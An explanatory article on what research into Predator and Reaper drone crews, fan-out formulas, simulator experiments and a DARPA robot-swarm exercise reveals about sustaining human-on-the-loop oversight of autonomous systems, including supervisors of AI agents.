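# What drone crew research reveals about sustaining human-on-the-loop oversight of autonomous agents

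## What do drone crews do, and what is human-on-the-loop oversight?

In human-on-the-loop oversight, a system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in or stop it. The term is common in military writing about autonomous weapons. It also describes how many people now work with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, mostly without human input. For example, a programmer may leave an agent writing code and check on it occasionally.

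Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied the crews of remotely piloted aircraft, or drones, to learn whether people can do this kind of watching well for whole shifts and for years. The most relevant aircraft here are two armed American drones, the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. Both can stay in the air far longer than one crew's shift, and US Air Force crews fly them from bases that may be on another continent.

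### A crew at work

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons by laser. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Sixta Rinehart, 2026), which draws on interviews with crews at several bases, notes that pilots are commissioned officers, while sensor operators often enlist straight from high school, some at 17. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission*, a third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, gathers information about targets, talks to ground troops and command centres, and makes sure the rest of the crew understands the mission.

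The crew works in a ground control station, a set of workstations with joysticks, instrument displays and live video. Other people support the crew. In *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, an Air Force public affairs account of a typical flight, Clausen mentions imagery analysts who watch the same video from elsewhere, an air operations center that decides where the aircraft goes, and a wing operations center that tracks weather and available crews.

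Crews hand over control of the aircraft several times in one flight. A launch crew near the runway flies the takeoff and climb over a direct radio link, then passes control to a crew in the United States. That crew flies the mission over a satellite link and hands the aircraft back for landing. The satellite link adds a lag between a pilot's input and the aircraft's reaction, which Sixta Rinehart puts at about two seconds.

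Crews also hand over in the middle of a mission, because a Reaper can fly for 27 hours, or 34 in its extended-range version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) gives the timetable of a Predator squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2005. The day shift ran from 6:30 to 15:00, the evening shift from 14:30 to 23:00 and the night shift from 22:30 to 7:00. Pilots and intelligence staff moved to a different shift every 7 to 14 days, and sensor operators every 90. According to Sixta Rinehart, debriefings and paperwork often extend a nominal eight-hour shift, and crew members can't predict who their partner will be on a given day.

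Drone crews spend most of a shift watching. A crew "might park a UAV [unmanned aerial vehicle] over a house" and wait for someone to enter or leave, the engineer Mary Cummings says in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. A former Predator squadron commander says in the same article that a crew may have to watch one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or months. Automation keeps the aircraft flying during these watches, and the crew's attention tends to decline, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. Occasionally, the same crew has to fire a missile and then inspect the result through a camera that shows bodies in detail.

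All this takes several people for one aircraft, so the crews' experience shows what prolonged remote watching does to people but not how one person copes with many machines, which almost none of them has ever had to do. The armed forces would like one person to control several aircraft, and *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed early research on this. The evidence on one person with many vehicles still comes mainly from simulators, delivery drones and one military robotics programme. Someone who supervises a dozen AI agents all day works long hours like a Predator crew and watches many machines like a simulator volunteer, and no large body of research covers that combination. Burnout rates among Reaper crews therefore don't show how many agents one person can handle, nor does a good score with eight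 simulated drones in an afternoon show what state a supervisor will be in after two years.

### In the loop, on the loop, and supervisory control

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sorts weapon systems by the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A semi-autonomous or "human in the loop" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a "human on the loop" weapon, operators can monitor an engagement and halt it. Once activated, a fully autonomous or "human out of the loop" weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. These definitions may change because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank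 CSIS.

Outside weapons policy, people use the terms more loosely. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses "in the loop" to mean some direct human involvement in a process and "on the loop" to mean oversight of a process that is otherwise automated. A clearer distinction is that if the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop carries on.

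A Reaper crew is in the loop for strikes, because a missile launches only when the pilot releases it, and on the loop for flying, because the autopilot keeps the aircraft circling whether or not anyone is watching the instruments. *Human in the loop* is therefore an incomplete description of any real system, and the military ethics guide *Principles into Practice* rightly criticizes the many people who use the phrase without defining which loop they mean.

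Users of AI agents can also be in the loop or on the loop. When Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February, the default settings of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, put users in the loop by requiring them to approve each action before the agent took it. Many users moved onto the loop as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but usage logs only record when users interrupted the agent, not whether they were watching the rest of the time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in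 Claude Code* (2026), in August 2026 the company began letting the agent act without approval for each action by default on most individual and team plans, with an automated check that blocks risky actions.

Supervisory control, the wider term, means setting goals for automated machines, monitoring them and intervening, instead of steering them by hand. Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop handles navigation, including routes, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost loop is the mission, where someone decides what to look at and what to do about it. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so a pilot who must fly by hand has little attention left for the mission. For the same reason, one person can supervise many aircraft only after automation has taken over the two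 inner loops.

In the simulator that Cummings's group built at MIT, an operator exercised supervisory control by marking an area of terrain for the drones to search. Anthropic reports that the company Nuro runs AI research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review in the morning. This is also supervisory control, because the engineers set the goal and judge the product, but nobody is on the loop if everyone is asleep while the agents work. *Principles into Practice* calls this kind of human input "after-the-loop".

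Under management by consent, an automated system proposes an action and waits for its supervisor's approval. Under management by exception, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it in time. In some of the experiments that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, management by consent gave better awareness and better scores with up to four drones. But the operator has to review every proposal, and with more vehicles or a faster mission, proposals can arrive faster than one person can review them.

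### Situation awareness, workload and automation bias

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a sensor operator who has followed a truck since dawn may know that when it stops at a certain crossroads, it always waits for a second vehicle, and can expect both to turn north. A colleague who has just sat down sees the same picture without this knowledge, which is why handovers are risky. Thompson and colleagues collected the evidence available in 2006. Several military drones had crashed during or because of a change of control. Air traffic controllers performed markedly worse in their first five minutes after taking over a position. Army drone operators told researchers that they preferred long turns at the controls to short ones because they kept a better grasp of the tactical situation. Replacing a tired crew with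 a fresh one therefore loses some of the understanding that the tired crew had built up.

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the person's capacity at that moment. A common measure is utilization, the share of working time the operator spends on tasks. Overload is a familiar danger. Cummings and colleagues report that in simulated missions against air defences, operators with a light load did well regardless of which software helped them, but their performance dropped under a heavy load. Estimates of fan-out, the number of vehicles or agents that one person can supervise at an acceptable standard, are based largely on how much workload an operator can handle. Having too little to do is also a problem. One of the MIT simulations needed the operator's input only 5 percent of the time, but MIT News reports that most participants kept themselves busy for 11 percent of the time,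 apparently because they wanted more to do.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The standard military example is the Patriot, an American air defence missile system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. The system would fire unless its operators vetoed the engagement, and they had about 15 seconds to do so. Cummings and colleagues add that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training, so bias was at most part of the cause. Automation bias can also occur when the machine must ask permission before acting. In an experiment with simulated combat drones that did so, the operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve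 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the company suspects that many people approve requests by reflex.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can use surveys and medical records to study people who do the real job, under real orders, for years. Collecting such data can take a lot of work. For the study at Nellis, Thompson and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers from a squadron that was flying missions over Iraq and Afghanistan, and 28 finished. The volunteers filled in questionnaires on fatigue, mood and boredom and wore wrist devices that recorded movement and rest. Before and after a shift they did mental arithmetic and a ten-minute reaction test, and the pilots also flew a simulated manoeuvre. The researchers could not interfere with combat operations, so they tested people whenever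 they were free, and the interval between tests varied. They also had no control group, so they compared the crews with published or earlier data on other groups. Researchers can use a design like this to find out whether a crew is slower at the end of a shift, but they can't separate the effect of the watching from that of the night work or the war.

Questionnaires also depend on honest answers, and medical records include only people who sought help. Sixta Rinehart found that crew members may avoid talking to support staff about their missions for fear of losing their security clearance, which would make both sources undercount distress. Her interviews describe how the work feels to crews, but they can't establish how common a problem is, and she avoids claiming that they do.

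In a simulator, researchers control what happens and can change one thing at a time. The MIT experiment had participants watch four simulated drones in four-hour sessions while a video camera recorded when they turned away from the screen, a record few operational studies could get. But colour codes marked the targets as hostile or friendly, and participants earned only points for destroying hostile ones. Results from different simulators are also hard to combine. Cummings and colleagues found that studies of how many vehicles one person can control differed in how much the automation did and in what they counted as control, so controlling twelve vehicles in one study and five in another may be quite different jobs.

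In field exercises, an operator works with real vehicles outdoors, where batteries run down and radios fail unexpectedly. These exercises are a good check on whether a laboratory result holds with real hardware. But they are expensive and short, with few operators and little chance to repeat a run under other conditions, so they are better evidence that something can be done than that an ordinary operator could do it every day.

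Investigations of accidents and strikes provide the most detailed evidence, including what each person saw and said and how many seconds remained. They are almost the only source on decisions made under real pressure. But investigators start from a failure and seldom count the shifts on which a crew was just as tired and the display just as confusing but nothing went wrong. Their reports can therefore identify a plausible cause but not how often it leads to harm.

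### Three tests of meaningful oversight

A person with a screen and a stop button is not necessarily overseeing anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions that must hold: the overseer has some action available that would avert the risk, knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help, is in command of his or her own conduct, and wants to prevent the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds a practical point, that an intervention must be feasible at the moment it is needed, given the time and effort it takes and what a delay would cost. For research on people at work, these conditions come down to three tests:

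- The supervisor notices a problem in time.
- The supervisor understands the problem well enough to judge it.
- The supervisor can change the outcome.

Self-control and good intentions are not listed separately because they act through the other abilities. An exhausted or embittered supervisor notices problems late or stops caring whether a judgement is right. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) warns that poor working conditions may erode motivation and attention and so weaken oversight. This is why shift patterns and burnout affect the safety of a system as well as the welfare of its crew.

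Oversight has to pass all three tests. The Patriot operators had a working veto but lacked a display they could trust and the training to question it, so they could not judge the engagement in the 15 seconds they had. Other supervisors see a problem coming and understand it but still cannot prevent it. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* argues that the speed of automated decisions will often rule out any useful intervention, and that network delay worsens the problem when the supervisor is far away. For a Reaper crew, that delay is about two seconds, which matters little while the aircraft circles a house but a great deal if a child walks into view after the crew has fired the missile.

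## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

A vehicle that runs for an hour without help takes far less of its supervisor's time than one that gets stuck every minute. Two computer scientists at Brigham Young University used this fact to write a formula that estimates fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise, from two measurements.

### The basic formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that drives in the compass direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The user can do something else while it drives. Neglect time (NT) is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance falls below a chosen minimum, such as a certain speed towards its goal. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to bring it back above that minimum. This includes working out what has gone wrong,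 which usually takes more effort than entering the new command.

Each vehicle goes through a repeating cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the operator for IT of that. Its share of the operator's time is therefore IT/(NT + IT). If the share is one tenth, ten vehicles fill the operator's time completely. Fan-out (FO) is the share turned upside down:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 20 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes, the formula gives 20/2 + 1 = 11 drones. The operator spends the first 2 minutes on one drone and the next 20 on the other ten, and finishes at minute 22, just as the first drone needs help again. A driver steering a car by hand can look away only for a moment, so neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1.

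Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes would raise fan-out to 21, and so would halving the interaction time to 1 minute. In practice it's hard to change one without changing the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gains nothing. They also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next tree. Fan-out then goes up even though each robot gets less done.

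### The 70 percent limit

With 11 drones, the operator in the example is busy all the time, and the schedule works only if every drone needs help exactly when its turn comes. One safeguard is to keep utilization, the share of time the operator is busy, below 70 percent. Each drone takes up 2 of the operator's every 22 minutes, or about 9 percent. Seven drones take up 64 percent and eight would take up 73, so the safeguard lowers the limit from 11 drones to 7.

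*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites three earlier works for the claim that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. One is a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, and another is a 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction. The third is an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were clearly worse with 16. The experimenters considered 70 percent a valid threshold for this task and thought it might hold for others, but they didn't test others.

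Queueing theory explains why an operator needs some slack. In the simplest model, calls for help arrive at random and jobs vary in length. The average wait before a job starts is then the average job length multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is utilization. With two-minute jobs, the wait is 2 minutes at 50 percent utilization, almost 5 minutes at 70 percent and 18 minutes at 90 percent. A small fleet has somewhat shorter queues, because a drone that is already waiting can't call again. The wait rises smoothly with utilization, so queueing alone wouldn't cause a sudden change at 70 percent. The right limit depends on how long the drones can wait, and a drone photographing a roof can wait longer than one that is low on fuel.

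Seventy percent is therefore a reasonable planning figure for work with occasional urgent calls, but not a known limit of human ability. Utilization also counts a minute spent adjusting a route the same as a minute spent deciding whether to fire. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from single robots that practise a task and sometimes need a person to step in to estimate that someone looking after ten of them would be busy 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. The paper acknowledges that several robots could still call at once, so even an operator with a low average workload could be briefly overloaded.

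### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that help begins the moment a vehicle needs it. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption and added wait time (WT), how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may have to wait for two reasons. The first is that the operator is busy with another vehicle. People can switch quickly between complex problems, but they solve them one at a time, so if three drones need help at the same time, for 2 minutes each, the third waits 4 minutes. The second is a loss of situation awareness, where the operator hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help. This can cause a delay of seconds to minutes, even when the operator has nothing else to do.

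In the earlier example, an average wait of 2 minutes cuts fan-out from 11 to 20/(2 + 2) + 1 = 6. Each drone now works properly for 20 minutes, waits for 2 and is helped for 2 more, so it is below standard for 4 minutes out of 24. With six drones, an average of one is below standard at any moment.

Those six drones keep the operator busy for only 12 of every 24 minutes. The formula therefore counts the waiting time as if it were the operator's work. Cummings and Mitchell justify this by arguing that the operator should have been helping the drone during that time. This is a defensible way to penalize delay, but it makes the formula deliberately cautious, and they present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone will manage. The wait also depends on the size of the fleet, so a wait measured with four drones may be different with eight.

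### An experiment with four simulated aircraft

To find out how much waiting really happens, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four identical simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own, but the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat area appearing or a system failure forcing a drone to return to base. The operator also had to prepare and fire weapons within set time windows and answer questions from a simulated superior.

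Most participants were students in officer training or serving officers. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three events sometimes occurred within a minute. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

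Participants worked with one of four levels of automation, three people to each:

- The table group saw the schedule as text and armed and fired the weapons themselves.
- The timeline group did the same work with the schedule drawn as coloured bars.
- The warning group had the timeline plus software that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes.
- The veto group had the timeline, and the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

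When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits from the busier session to the formula, their estimates of capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. Problems the operator hadn't noticed made up 63 percent of wait time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a technical report on the same experiment, attributes only 5 and 11 percent to queues. The rest was time when the operator was already working on a drone that was below standard, which the formula counts as interaction time.

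Most of the lost time came from operators failing to notice problems in time, which is the first test of oversight. The usual explanation, that machines wait in line for an overloaded supervisor, covers only a small part of what went wrong. Faster controls would have shortened the queues but done little to help a drone that the operator had forgotten.

The percentages for queues and unnoticed problems are uncertain because logs don't directly show what an operator has noticed. The researchers reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, drone positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. They counted a wait as queueing if the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one soon afterwards. They attributed any other wait to lost awareness if the operator wasn't working on the drone. In some of those cases, the operator may have seen the problem and decided it could wait.

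Mitchell and colleagues also found that participants with more unnoticed waiting had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.89, compared with −0.59 for queueing. Part of the correlation with unnoticed waiting comes from how the study measured the two, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of wait time.

### Why a 30-second veto did not prevent the loss

The veto group worked under management by exception. The software did the routine arming and firing, so this group had the shortest total wait time, and it also did best on several other measures. Its estimated capacity still fell by 36 percent once waiting was included, mainly because of problems that the operators hadn't noticed.

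The software left operators to steer the drones around new threats, get them to the right targets on time and decide whether each attack was still appropriate. The veto boxes appeared only before arming and firing. No box appeared when a drone was heading into a danger area, so the operator had to be watching the map. Cummings and Mitchell had predicted that this level of automation would eliminate the time drones spent waiting because operators hadn't noticed an expected event, but that complacent operators might miss unexpected ones.

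The veto also depended on the operator remembering recent orders. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target, and a red message with a sound notified the operator. The veto box for a cancelled target looked like all the others, so if the operator forgot the message, the drone fired. Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. The veto group and the table group made more of these errors than the other two groups.

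Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, interpret the veto group's errors as possible automation bias. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it, because the table group fired its weapons by hand and made the same kind of error, and the differences between the groups were far from statistically significant. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this explanation. They suggest that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action could have severe consequences, such as releasing a weapon, and more acceptable for reconnaissance. Management by exception is already common in civilian work. According to *Attune* (2026), people who remotely monitor robots in mature deployments either watch camera feeds continuously or respond only when alerted.

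### How warnings about busy periods backfired

The warning group had software that was supposed to prevent overload. It searched the next 15 minutes for moments when several drones would need arming, firing or a damage check at once. It highlighted those moments, muted the colours of the rest of the timeline and suggested rescheduling one of the attacks. Operators could follow the advice by asking their superiors to delay an attack. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment always failed.

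In the busier session, this group had the lowest scores and the longest waits. They requested more delays than any other group, and while they were changing the upcoming schedule, they failed to notice drones that needed help immediately.

Several features of the aid encouraged this. The software dealt with one clash at a time, and moving one attack changed the drone's arrival time at all its later targets, so fixing one clash could create another, and there was often something left to fix. The display also made later problems look as urgent as imminent ones. A clash predicted for the next 5 minutes was very likely to happen, while one 10 to 15 minutes away might well disappear without any action. Operators allowed for this difference when they had time to think, but under pressure they treated all the warnings as equally likely.

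Once they turned to a drone, people in the warning group dealt with it faster than those in the table and timeline groups, but they weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had. A designer who measured only interaction time would have wrongly concluded that the aid increased capacity. This is the experiment's best argument for including wait time in the formula. The result also shows that a display can look helpful in the quieter session, where the groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and fail when the operator most needs it.

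Overloaded operators either temporarily ignored part of the fleet or kept trying to look after all four drones. Cummings and Mitchell describe one operator of each kind. The first concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a danger area. The second left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, missed six targets and routed a drone through a threat area. Deliberately letting some drones wait seems to work better, although two people are too few to prove it.

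### What twelve people can and cannot establish

Each group had three people, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the group's result. This makes the comparisons between levels of automation the weakest part of the experiment. The overall difference in scores between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.076), and the difference in unnoticed wait time was not significant (p = 0.144). The warning group did score significantly worse than the veto group in the busier session, but that still compares three people with three others. The size of the reduction for any one design, including the 36 percent for the veto, could easily be different in a larger study.

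The effect of workload is much better supported, because all 12 participants did both sessions and could be compared with themselves. In the busier session, scores fell and waiting due to unnoticed problems rose (p = 0.001 for both). Unnoticed problems also accounted for the largest part of the waiting in both sessions, and their share didn't differ significantly between the groups. These are the more reliable findings, at least for short missions with recently trained operators.

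The capacity estimates are extrapolations. Everyone in the experiment supervised exactly four drones, so it couldn't show whether an operator would cope with the number the formula gave. Cummings and Mitchell warn about the small sample and about applying specific results to other kinds of work.

### How many vehicles operators managed in other simulators

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* lists the largest number of vehicles that an operator controlled effectively in each of nine comparisons from earlier studies. The numbers range from 1 to 12 and depend largely on whether the operator had to navigate.

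| Simulated task | Who navigated | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drone without aids | Operator | 1 |
| Small reconnaissance drones with a navigation aid or automatic alerts | Operator, in one case with software help | 2 |
| Reconnaissance and combat drones, three sets of studies | Mostly software, with the operator's approval | 4 to 5 |
| Search munitions that coordinate their own attacks | Software | 8 |
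| Air traffic control | Software, subject to veto | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software | 12 |

In all the drone and missile studies, software kept the vehicles in stable flight. The numbers for missiles and munitions are high partly because operators had little to do. These weapons fly fast and only one way, with little time or fuel for anything beyond a change of target. Watching twelve of them is simpler than continually planning routes and making decisions for five reusable drones. In most of the studies, experts judged by observation whether performance was acceptable, so the meaning of "effectively" varied. Cummings and her co-authors estimated the levels of automation afterwards from the published descriptions, so the trend in the table is plausible but approximate.

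Ground robots generally produced lower numbers, because terrain gives them more opportunities to get stuck. *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004) concluded that one operator could feasibly control two semi-autonomous vehicles in desert or woodland. *Plan or not* (2014) reports that fan-out in a search-and-rescue task was 2.30, or two whole robots, when the robots could plan for themselves, and 1.66, or one whole robot, when they couldn't.

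One person can supervise more vehicles when the task is simpler. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a study by Olsen and a colleague in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that this number depended heavily on the task, and the paper adds that some tasks have no such plateau.

Better displays and two decades of progress in automation haven't much changed how many vehicles one person can supervise when each needs individual attention. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the buildings their simulated drones were inspecting. The pilots could control and supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. Beyond that, their workload rose and they began reacting to alerts instead of following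 the fleet. Six pilots are too few to establish a general limit, but the change in how they worked matters more than the exact number, because someone with 15 drones may still keep the mission going while understanding much less of it.

### Does the formula predict the real limit?

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared the formulas with an observed limit. Twelve people used 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video. The number of objects collected rose with the number of robots up to six, then levelled off. Losses were clearly higher with six or eight robots than with two or four. The best fleet size was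 therefore between four and six, depending on the value of a robot relative to an object.

The basic formula gave inconsistent predictions. When Crandall and Cummings used measurements from sessions with few robots, it predicted a low limit, and the prediction rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session. It gave the right range only when they already had data from sessions with six or eight robots. Interaction time explained little of this, since it differed by only slightly more than two seconds between the smallest and largest fleets, but neglect time changed drastically. People with two robots had time to spare and often interrupted a robot that was doing fine. People with eight left the robots alone for longer and also sent them deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator's habits and can't simply be copied from the robot's specifications.

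With wait time included, the formula gave similar estimates whichever fleet the measurements came from, but the estimates were too low. One likely reason is that the formula counts waiting as time when the operator is busy. The correction of 36 to 67 percent in the four-drone experiment may therefore be too large, although the problem it corrects for is real. Planners get a better warning from the version with wait time than from the basic one, but only a trial with the full fleet can show whether a particular number of vehicles is safe.

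Both formulas also assume the vehicles are identical and independent. For a mixed fleet, a planner can add up each vehicle's share of the operator's time, but this leaves out the effort of switching between different kinds of problem. Vehicles that depend on one another are harder to treat this way because one failure may stop several. Cooperation can also help, since an operator can instruct a whole group without attending to each member. *GURU* (2026) mentions field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots this way, although the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

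The assumption that the performance threshold is known is more basic. If an inspection company accepts blurred images, its drones need help less often, so fan-out rises even though neither the drones nor the operator has improved. A fan-out figure therefore means little without the standard the vehicles had to meet. Somebody must also be able to tell when a vehicle falls below that standard. This is easy when a robot is stuck behind a rock, but much harder when it is searching the wrong area, or when an AI agent's finished work looks correct but isn't.

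Operators can't be relied on to find the right number either. In a follow-up to the maze experiment with 64 participants, Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, again found the best results with four to six vehicles. People with eight could have matched those results by leaving two outside, and some did. But the average participant with eight sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. They also tended to send too many in near the end, then rushed to get them out, often too late.

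A system that monitors the operator might catch such mistakes earlier. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that adapts fan-out for use during a mission. It uses the changing time pressure and a record of where the operator is looking to predict when supervision is about to fail. This is closer to what a supervisor needs than a fixed number, because a fleet that is manageable for most of an hour can be too large for the few minutes when several vehicles need help.

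## How have some operators supervised about a hundred vehicles?

In the simulator studies, one person could handle about a dozen vehicles at most, and far fewer when each needed individual attention. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has led two studies of people in charge of many more. In one, a commander sent a swarm of robots through a mock town for the US military. In the other, pilots watched a simulated fleet of delivery drones over the Dallas area. They could supervise so many because they commanded groups of vehicles or the whole fleet, and the vehicles dealt with most of their own problems.

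### A robot swarm in a mock town

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme to develop swarms of small robots for use in cities. The programme's last field exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm.

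The swarm consisted of small rovers and drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed markers that stood for clues, civilians, enemies, explosives and a high-value target. Some markers could disable a robot by radio. The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the swarm. A virtual-reality headset showed the commander a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols for the robots and their tasks. The commander could point at a robot to see its battery level and planned route.

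Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that divided the work into phases and assigned tasks to groups of robots. The commander started a phase with a single signal. The commander could also order extra tasks, such as surveying a building, without choosing the robots, because software picked nearby ones with the right equipment. Those robots then planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

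The commander was the only person giving orders to the swarm, but other team members watched for safety hazards, passed on instructions about what to do next and changed the drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. On the day when the team tried hardest to keep everything moving, one commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. Fewer than that were active at any one moment, because robots kept landing or being disabled. The largest fleet, with 140 physical and 50 simulated robots, had two commanders.

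### What overloaded the commanders

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. An algorithm used these recordings and readings from a noise meter to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 percent) were in overload, which is roughly half an hour out of 17 hours.

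The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, when hardly any real robots were moving. The mobile network linking the robots to the commander had been failing since the start of the shift. After trying a test flight with two drones, the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was struggling to get commands through. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles working on tasks, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Simulated vehicles are easier to command because they never block one another's way, but the contrast suggests workload depended more on how much was going wrong than on the number of vehicles.

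Real robots did get in each other's way. When the team launched as many as possible for a group of distinguished visitors, many got stuck near the launch area. A commander would normally wait for the robots to free themselves, but with the visitors watching, this one intervened early. More than half of that shift's overload estimates came in the 35 minutes of the visit. The highest estimate of the whole exercise came when the commander was trying to tell which robots were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled.

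Both commanders said that choosing robots one by one was hard work. At one stage, the software couldn't be trusted to keep simulated and real drones apart when it assigned tasks, so one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about another occasion, when position data arrived at least half a minute late. On a windy day, some drones began falling from the sky while the display wasn't updating. The commander knew to bring the rest home, and teammates were urging it, but the commander couldn't issue the order until the data came back.

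Group commands therefore save effort only while the group behaves as expected. Once the commander has to handle robots individually, each one takes up time again, as in the fan-out formula. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment that recorded operators' heart rate and skin response. They were under less pressure when the swarm carried out a plan without help than when a plan failed and they had to step in again.

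Talking to teammates also adds to the workload. Both OFFSET commanders mentioned this effort, especially with a teammate who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, NASA researchers studying one set of multi-drone operations found that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did.

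The 3 percent figure is approximate. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. They instead used a constant average from a model of someone supervising a single drone, which couldn't show peaks in visual workload. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and some shifts had no speech data. But stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so some of the recorded overload may not have been real.

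The evidence from Adams and colleagues supports the conclusion that an expert with a support team can direct a swarm of this size for shifts of up to three and a half hours, which is narrower than the plain yes they give to the question in their title. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Because of rain, four of the 12 recorded shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The researchers report that the commanders completed their missions, but they measured workload, not how many markers the swarm missed or how long stuck robots went without help. The mission could also succeed even if many cheap robots were lost, a standard that would be unacceptable for passenger aircraft.

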